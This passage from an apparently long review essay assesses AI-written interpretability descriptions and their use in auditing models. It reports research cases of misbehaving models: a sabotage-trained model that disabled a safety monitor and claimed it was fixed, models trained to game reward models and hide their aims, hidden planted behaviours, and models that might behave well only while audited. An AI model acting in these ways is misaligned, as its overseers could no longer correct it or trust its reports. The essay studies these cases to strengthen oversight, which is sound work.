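The annotators also wrote their own description of each feature before predicting, so the check compares people who write and predict with AI models that do both. It can't isolate GPT-5-mini's skill as a judge, but it does incidentally compare people with AI. Wherever the two predictions differ, exactly one is right, so a 97.3% match means that the annotators' average accuracy was within 2.7 points of the AI's. The annotators were recruited from a university and had high-school-level English. On these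 features, then, ordinary readers and the AI did almost equally well, which may reflect how easy the features were more than how well either wrote descriptions.

*From Input to Output* checks a more difficult judgement. For each feature, an agent explains how the text that activates the feature relates to the words the feature promotes. In the paper's example, a feature activates on words about cats and promotes affectionate words such as "cute". DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated these explanations from 1 to 5, with 4 or more counting as a pass. Two researchers rated 40 of the explanations blind. They agreed with the model's pass-or-fail decisions on 38 and 37 of them, and their ratings had rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with the model's. The two researchers' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.87 with each other.

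These correlations are higher than GPT-5-mini's partly because the team deliberately chose features with low, middle and high scores, which gave the judges more variation to agree about. A second model judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, rated the explanations for all 250 features in the main experiment, most of which had passed. It agreed with DeepSeek on only 80.4% of pass decisions, and the rank correlation was 0.65. The two samples were so different that the people may not have been closer to DeepSeek than GPT-5.6 Sol was.

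Another reason for caution is that both researchers co-wrote the paper, so they knew the agent and its aims well. They also rated whether an explanation was plausible given the evidence collected for it, and a person and a model can both find a neat explanation convincing when the feature does something else. Agreement with people shows that a model can judge as those people do, including any mistakes they make.

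### Can readers use the text?

A prediction test avoids the problem of plausible but wrong descriptions because it checks predictions against the component's activations. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) gave specialist readers such a test in *Explanations that Transfer*.

Bouchacourt and Brison work at the French health company Doctolib and study search systems that find medical literature to answer a question. Such a system turns each question and each passage into a list of numbers, then looks for passages whose lists are similar to the question's. The researchers trained an SAE on these lists. MedGemma, a small medical language model, then described each SAE feature from the passages and questions that activated it most.

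Five medical experts then read descriptions of 30 features, each with one new passage, and rated from 1 to 4 whether the passage would activate the feature. Half of the passages activated their feature. The experts' average ratings had an AUROC of 0.92, meaning that a random activating passage got a higher rating than a random inactive one 92% of the time. The averages classified 27 of the 30 passages correctly, and all three errors were activating passages that the experts rejected.

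This shows that clinicians can use good descriptions of this kind, but it is much weaker evidence about typical ones. The 30 features came from the 60 highest-scoring of the SAE's 3,072, and the scores measured how well a model could predict activations from the descriptions. The experts therefore saw only descriptions that had already worked for a model. With only 30 passages, the 95% interval for the share correct is also wide, from about 73% to 98%. Averaging five people's ratings also removes some of their individual errors, so a single clinician would probably do a little worse.

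MedGemma's own predictions, made over a much wider set of features, had a correlation of only 0.44 with the activations, compared with 0.81 for the experts' averaged predictions. The experts may well be better readers, but we can't tell by how much because the sets of features differ. Using the same descriptions, MedGemma's correlation fell to between 0.23 and 0.33 on five collections of medical text that the SAE had not trained on.

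Bouchacourt and Brison also compared the descriptions with simpler aids. MedGemma's correlation was 0.44 when it read the written descriptions and 0.31 when it read the examples they came from, which were the raw passages and questions that had activated the feature. A list of the most distinctive words in those examples, which a program can produce by counting, also gave 0.44. On four of the five unfamiliar collections, the written descriptions did slightly better than the lists. If clinicians also did as well with a word list, much of the work of writing sentences would be unnecessary for this kind of feature. Most of these features seem to stand for topics, though, and a word list would be less help with a feature that depends on grammar or context.

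Descriptions can also help explain why a search went wrong. One question asked which laboratory tests newborns taking oral retinoids need, and how often. The passage with the answer ranked 23rd, while a passage about acne patients ranked fourth. The acne passage scored higher on features described as "laboratory", "retinoids" and "surveillance", and the correct one scored higher only on "infant health". A developer can see that matches on three topics outweighed a match on the patient group. The example is persuasive, but a trial would be needed to show that developers find such faults faster or more often with the descriptions than without them.

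*Beyond Top Activations* includes a small test of another practical use, searching for a neuron by its description. For each class in a new set of images, the team picked the ResNet-50 neuron whose description was closest to the class name, then measured how well that neuron's activations separated the class from the rest. The average AUC on a set of ten everyday classes was 0.79 with Linear Explanations and 0.70 with Describe-and-Dissect. The team did not test descriptions from MAIA or human writers.

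### Descriptions of a radiology model

The results from medical search do not carry over easily to medical images. Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues studied MAIRA-2, a model that drafts chest X-ray reports, in *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025). They trained an SAE with 16,384 features on the model, had GPT-4o describe nearly all of them, and scored the descriptions by detection.

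Only 288 features, or 1.8%, had an F1 score above 0.75. About 46% scored below 0.5, which is what random guessing would give if the test has equal numbers of activating and inactive examples. On such a test, many descriptions did worse than accepting every example, which gives 100% recall, 50% precision and an F1 score of 0.67.

The best descriptions were specific. A feature for the placement or removal of chest tubes scored 0.96, and one for an abnormally twisted or calcified aorta scored 0.89. Seventeen of the worst features shared the description "Comparative analysis of current and prior imaging findings", which fits a large share of radiology reports. Recall was consistently higher than precision, so the descriptions tended to be too broad.

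The evidence may be partly to blame. GPT-4o saw the report for each X-ray but not the X-ray itself, because Bouzid and colleagues had doubts about how reliably general-purpose models interpret chest images. If a feature responded to something visible in the X-ray that the report didn't mention, GPT-4o could not have described it, and a scorer working from the same report could not have recognized it.

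A low score could also mean that the feature follows no pattern a person would recognize. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, argue more generally that scoring features through descriptions makes it hard to separate how interpretable the features are from how well the descriptions were written and scored. Radiologists could help separate the two for MAIRA-2 by looking at the X-rays for a sample of the low-scoring features, without any description, and trying to predict which new X-rays activate each feature. If they succeeded for a feature, it would have a visible pattern that GPT-4o missed.

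### Letting experts choose blind

Few studies of real components have experts choose between an expert's description and an AI system's without knowing which is which, though several come close. MAIA's crowd workers made this blind choice, but for synthetic neurons. Graduate students in the study by Gur-Arieh and colleagues and the two researchers in *From Input to Output* rated descriptions of real features, but AI wrote all the descriptions. Choi and colleagues had an expert and an AI system describe the same 100 real neurons, but language models scored the descriptions.

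Those 100 pairs would make a cheap pilot study. If five experts judged each pair, and votes on the same neuron had a correlation of 0.3, the margin of error would be about 6.5 percentage points. The study would show whether experts also favor the AI system, which leads in simulation scores, but it would still compare that system with only one human writer.

A full study would start with a random sample of components, including those that score badly on automatic tests. They should come from a newly trained model or SAE, so that no AI system can have read about them. At least two experts would describe each component independently, using their own tools, and record how long they took. The study should include the AI system twice, once with a single attempt and once with as many drafts as its users would normally run, because Choi and colleagues' result may depend a lot on the number of drafts.

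Blinding the judges to who wrote each description would be difficult, since experts read a lot of AI-written text and might recognize its style. An editor could put all the descriptions into the same form, such as one sentence of at most 30 words, and the human writers could check that theirs had kept their meaning. But a strict limit might remove the qualifications that make a careful description better, so it would be worth running part of the study with the original texts. The judges should also guess who wrote each description. If they guess correctly much more than half the time, the blinding has failed.

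The judges should be experts who wrote none of the descriptions and have no stake in the AI system. They need evidence that neither writer saw: strong and weak activations, inputs that closely resemble activating ones but don't activate the component, and the effect of changing the component's activation. They should also be able to try their own inputs. For a medical model, each judgement might need a clinician to say what an image shows and an interpretability researcher to say what the component does with it.

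A result close to 50% could mean that the two writers are equally good or that the judges can't tell good descriptions from bad ones. To find out which, researchers could include some pairs where one description has a deliberate fault, such as a missing exception or a category that is too wide. If judges often miss these faults, their verdicts can't show that experts and AI systems write equally good descriptions.

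The study should include readers as well as judges, because the description experts prefer may not help readers most. For example, Parkhamchuk and Payne's fuller description of the "so far" feature was more complete than the automatic one but much less useful to the model applying it. A separate group of readers would see one randomly assigned description per component and predict that component's activations on new inputs. Other readers would get one of the following instead: only the exemplars, a list of typical words, a description of a different component, or nothing. Comparing these groups would show how much of the readers' accuracy comes from the description.

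The study would need roughly 2,300 votes, from five judges on each of 460 components, to have an 80% chance of showing that two equally good writers are within 5 points of each other. If an expert takes 20 minutes to write a description and 5 minutes to judge a pair, two writers per component would need about 310 hours and the judges about 190, which is considerable but not prohibitive. Crowd workers could make most of the readers' predictions for general subjects, but medical components would need clinicians for that too.

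## What do the results mean for human oversight of models?

Even if experts beat AI systems in every comparison, they could not describe a whole model by hand. People who oversee large models will have to rely on machine-written descriptions or go without, so they need to know how best to spend their limited time checking them. They also need to know whether descriptions help anyone find dangerous behaviour.

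### Twenty-seven thousand hours

The figures from Choi and colleagues show the problem for a small Llama model. At their expert's pace, describing every neuron in its main processing layers would take one person

$$458{,}752 \times 3.6 \text{ minutes} \approx 27{,}500 \text{ hours}$$

or almost 14 years of full-time work. This covers only one sign of activation. Describing both the positive and the negative side of every neuron would take about 55,000 hours, which at an assumed wage of $50 an hour comes to $2.75 million. The automated method described both sides for about $21,000, or $0.046 per neuron, and about a quarter of that paid for scoring.

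At the same pace, the 34 million features in Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE would take two million hours, or about a thousand working years. Much of the work might need redoing after the developer retrained the model.

Reading the 917,504 descriptions for the small Llama model, at five seconds each, would take one person more than seven months of full-time work. In practice, people search the descriptions for words that interest them, or let another AI system group them by topic. Choi and colleagues report that their own tool's grouping sometimes failed to produce informative clusters. A person using such a tool sees only a small selection of the descriptions, chosen by software.

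### What a few hundred checks can show

Experts can still find out how often the descriptions are wrong. The review that failed 19 of 50 Delphi descriptions left the true failure rate anywhere from about a quarter to a half. To estimate a rate near 38% to within 5 percentage points, an expert would have to check

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.38 \times 0.62}{0.05^2} \approx 362$$

randomly chosen descriptions. At five minutes each, that is about 30 hours.

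The number of checks needed hardly depends on how many descriptions there are. About 360 checks are enough for 16,000 features or 34 million. *Understanding AI from the Inside* instead suggests that auditors review a fixed share of the descriptions, such as 5%. That would mean a manageable 800 checks for an SAE with 16,000 features, but 1.7 million for one with 34 million. Checking a fixed number of descriptions for each kind of component would make better use of experts' time.

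The same review more usefully suggests blinding the experts, so that they don't know whether they were given a description because it was drawn at random, flagged by an automatic check, or already confirmed by another method. An expert who knows that a description has passed three checks will probably read it less critically.

### Rare components and good averages

A random sample provides very little information about rare components. Suppose 100 of a model's million features matter for safety. A sample of 362 features has about a 3.6% chance of including any of them. If all 100 descriptions were wrong, the overall failure rate would rise by 0.01 percentage points.

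Experts could, for example, check every feature whose description mentions deception, which would take about 83 hours for a thousand features. This would catch features wrongly labeled "deception" but miss deception features with harmless-sounding labels. If one feature in 10,000 is mislabeled in this second way, experts would need to check about 30,000 random features to have a 95% chance of finding one, which would take 2,500 hours.

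Choosing components by what they do would be more efficient. Researchers could collect cases in which the model behaves badly, measure which components most affect its behaviour in those cases, and have experts study those components regardless of their labels. This only works for kinds of bad behaviour that someone has already seen or can provoke. *Understanding AI from the Inside* therefore recommends that auditors report how much they examined. For example, an auditor could claim that there is no deception circuit among the top 10% of components by measured influence, which other people can assess, instead of overclaiming that the model has none.

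The same problem has come up in audits of behaviour. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic and kept two harmless versions for comparison. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one saboteur disabled the monitor's detection functions and reported that the service was fixed. An auditing agent produced and scored about 2,100 test conversations, but its average scores and overall report exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

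A human auditor, Bowman, identified all five models correctly within two hours, mostly by reading the conversations with the highest scores. The agent had flagged the sabotage in nearly all the individual cases but lost the evidence when it combined them. For example, if ten conversations out of 2,000 score 10 and the rest average 2, the overall average is only 2.04, but sorting by score puts all ten at the top.

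The result comes from one auditor and five models, and the saboteurs had not been trained to hide. The harmless versions also misbehaved more than ordinary Claude models do. All three saboteurs would have stood out by their averages if they had been compared with the production version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The result is still a good reason to give human reviewers the extreme cases as well as a random sample.

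### Do descriptions help auditors find anything?

Accurate descriptions are useful for oversight only if they help someone discover what a model will do. Researchers test this with auditing games, in which one group plants a behaviour in a model and another group, or an AI agent, tries to find it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran such a game with four teams of people. They first trained a model on invented documents about 52 flaws in reward models, the systems that imitate human ratings during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these flaws, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, and to hide why it did so. The model also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models.

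Three teams had access to the model's internals and its training data, and all three discovered this aim. The fourth team, which could only prompt the model, did not discover it. The fastest team used SAE features to find the documents that revealed the aim, but Marks and colleagues showed that an ordinary search for text with similar meaning could have found them too. Since the successful teams had both the internals and the data, their success doesn't show how much the internals contributed.

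Agents later played the same game. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that a single agent with interpretability tools succeeded 13% of the time and often failed because it fixed on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. If the runs were independent and the right answer were easy to recognise, four runs would be enough to reach that rate, since $1 - 0.87^4 \approx 0.43$. The parallel agents probably repeated one another's mistakes, or the combining step missed some correct answers.

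A newer kind of description did better in this game. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe the model's whole internal state at one token, where an SAE label describes a single feature. One language model turns the list of activations $h$ into text, and a second turns the text back into a list $\hat h$. Training reduces the squared error

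$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2$$

so the text has to carry enough information to rebuild the activations. The finished systems, called NLAs, recover 60% to 80% of the variation in them.

Agents with an NLA could identify the planted aim without seeing any training data, while SAEs did not reliably help, with or without the data. The NLA's text at the start of the model's reply sometimes explicitly mentioned "reward model biases". However, its developers had built it from a copy of the model under audit, so it had indirectly been trained on the invented documents. They had also extended the grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, which is reasonable but favours the NLA. The NLA helped agents find the reason behind the odd behaviours, but it did not help them find significantly more of the individual behaviours.

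One planted behaviour is a narrow basis for judging a tool. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models with 14 different behaviours, such as flattery or a hidden preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and had an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigate them. The agent could name ten suspected behaviours and succeeded if any of them was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It used a second AI system to write many varied openings and had the model continue each as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

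SAEs helped in some cases but brought little benefit overall. In one group of runs on models with a hidden opposition to AI regulation, the agent's successes rose from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16 when it could see SAE features about AI governance. Two tools that only sampled more of the model's text did better, at 15 in 16.

The agent also missed good evidence. In a model that cheats on programming tests, the SAE found features labelled as input and output formats for competitive programming problems. These labels were a strong clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code, so more accurate labels would hardly have helped.

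These results also depend on how researchers plant a behaviour. On average, the five tools that use internals raised the agent's success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. On the models with the stronger kind, the same tools lowered success by about 4 points. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that the success of audits using only conversation had a correlation of 0.79 with how readily a model put its planted bias into words. Success in auditing games therefore partly measures how readily a model talks about its planted behaviour.

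### No gain on ordinary behaviour

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by studying behaviours that nobody had planted. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B read a short function with the parameters "max" and "min" and misstated the range of numbers it returns in 26 of 30 replies. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names had evidently caused it.

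They collected many such cases and turned them into a prediction test. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, then estimated the chance that the change would affect the behaviour. The correct answer was yes if the behaviour's frequency changed by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it changed by 15 points or less. Some agents saw only the conversation. Others could also make up to five calls to one of three tools: an NLA, an SAE with machine-written labels, or an "activation oracle", a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

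None of the tools improved the predictions. The result was the same with predictors from OpenAI and Google, and after another AI system tried overnight to improve each tool's instructions and settings. The null result is more convincing because Karvonen had led the work that introduced activation oracles and the other three authors had helped develop NLAs.

This is probably because a planted behaviour often leaves a concept inside the model that appears nowhere in the prompt, so it stands out. The cause of ordinary behaviour is usually already in the prompt. A tool may show that the model is representing parameter names and number ranges, but the agent can see both in the conversation. It needs to know whether one causes the other, and the NLA's text stated such a link for only 0.6% of the changes that had an effect.

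In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* cited this study as evidence that current mechanistic tools do not clearly help interpretability agents. This is an accurate summary of the experiment but too broad as a general statement, since NLAs had helped agents in the auditing game. The agents in Karvonen's test also could not experiment on the model, because an experiment would have given them the answer, whereas Khan and colleagues' agents had described circuits better when they could run experiments. Changing the prompt could reveal the cause of every behaviour in Karvonen's test. Interpretability tools may be more valuable where no such check exists, for example when a model internally represents a situation as a possible test but its output does not mention this, although the tools' failure on the easier cases is not encouraging.

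None of these studies varied the quality of the descriptions, so they don't show whether more accurate ones lead to better audits. A direct test would be to give agents the same SAE with the usual descriptions, expert-corrected ones, or ones shuffled between features. If agents did as well with shuffled descriptions as with correct ones, there would be little reason to improve the descriptions, at least for that kind of audit.

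### When the checker shares the writer's mistakes

AI systems often write descriptions, score them and then use them in an audit. If these systems all come from one model family, a mistake they share can pass every check.

Suppose 20% of descriptions are wrong and a scorer catches 90% of the wrong ones. Then 2% of all descriptions are wrong and undetected. Now suppose half of the mistakes come from a misunderstanding that the writer and scorer share, so the scorer never catches those. The undetected share rises to 11%. A second scorer from the same family would lower it only to about 10%, because it would catch most of the remaining independent mistakes but none of the shared ones.

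The model that writes descriptions and the model that scores them can become alike through training, as in the Transluce system. Choi and colleagues first trained a scorer on descriptions from their writing model. They used it to pick the best descriptions, trained a second scorer on these, and then trained new writing models on descriptions with high scores. They warn that the scorer may learn to link descriptions to activations in ways no person would understand, which would raise the scores of descriptions that are less useful to people. However, their main result also held with a scorer that had no such training.

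NLAs provide a clearer example, because their two models are trained together. If a passage refers to a historical dynasty, the NLA's description may name a particular king whom the passage never mentions. Because the general subject is right, the second model can still rebuild the activations fairly well, and training does little to remove the false detail. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about themes were more reliable than specific ones, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighbouring tokens.

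*Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends generating each description several times, including with different models, and reviewing any that disagree. This catches unstable descriptions but misses errors that every model makes. Models from different companies may share some errors because they learn from much of the same text. The describing model might also mislead its readers on purpose, in which case agreement between copies of it would not be reassuring.

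Measurements are a better safeguard than a second opinion. Karvonen and colleagues did not trust their investigating agent's explanations, and instead based every answer in their test on how often the behaviour occurred before and after the change. Those numbers don't depend on which model proposed the change. But someone still has to decide what to measure. If neither the description's writer nor its tester thinks of trying "Peru" on FIND's function for capitals, no measurement will reveal the exception. Experts can use their limited time well by writing a few inputs of their own for each description in their sample before looking at the ones the AI system chose.

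### Who should do which part?

Researchers disagree about how much of this work people should keep. The most cautious treat every machine-written description as a hypothesis for people to test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend NLAs for generating hypotheses. In one of their cases, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the NLA's text suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

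Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which an NLA had suggested a cause, and found that Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. If so, the NLA added little to what a model could guess without it. Still, a guess is more useful when evidence from inside the model supports it, because investigators can't test every plausible idea. The four cases don't show how much time the NLA saved in choosing which ideas to test. People also don't have to do all the testing themselves. In Karvonen's study, an agent investigated a behaviour with 5 to 15 experiments, at a cost of about $1 to $2.

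The MAIA team argued in 2024 that agents add to human oversight without replacing it. Their agent needed a person to notice confirmation bias and faulty images, and they warned that its failure to find a problem did not mean there was none. The obvious difficulty is the time that supervision takes. A person who spent four minutes checking each of MAIA's descriptions would take longer than Transluce's expert took to write one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that a thorough-looking report can make readers trust it too much. The sabotage audit is the best evidence for the MAIA team's view, and it worked because Bowman read a small number of well-chosen conversations.

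In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (2026), Barez proposes that specialists ask the questions and agents do the analysis. In one of his examples, a doctor asks why a model suggested iron deficiency, and an agent explains which associations inside the model led to that answer. The doctor objects that those associations don't hold for this patient's group, so the agent changes the model permanently and checks for side effects. Barez would judge explanations by whether they help specialists catch errors, which is a better standard than whether people find them convincing.

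The doctor can judge the medicine but cannot tell whether the agent's account of the model is true. Mistakes matter even more when changes to the model are permanent, as another of the agenda's examples unintentionally shows. A patient has a cough and shortness of breath after a long flight, and the model suggests a lung infection. The agenda treats jet lag as the more probable explanation, which the model has neglected. But jet lag does not cause breathlessness, and these symptoms after a long flight can be signs of a blood clot in the lung. "Correcting" the model towards jet lag could make it more dangerous for every later patient. A system like this would need a second specialist to approve each change, and tests on other cases before the change took effect. The agenda is a proposal and reports no trial of it.

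The most ambitious approach is to let agents run whole audits, as Bricken and colleagues did. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* describes future agents that would re-examine entire public collections of features and record the tests behind each description. These records would make sampling much more informative, since an expert could see what the agent had tried and left out. This is also the only approach in which the human time required need not grow with the size of the model.

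So far the results don't justify leaving people out of oversight. A single agent solved the auditing game 13% of the time, and the agent in the sabotage audit exposed one of three saboteurs. Newer models have since overtaken the ones these agents used, so current agents may do better. A model may also recognise an audit and behave well until it ends, and a more capable auditor would not automatically solve that problem. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured how well the conversations in automated audits pass for real use. The average "realism win rate" rose from 4.6% to 32.8% when the auditing agent could use real instructions, tools and code. The audited models cheated about as often either way, so they may not have been reacting to the artificial setting, though a model that was hiding something would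 have more reason to react to it.
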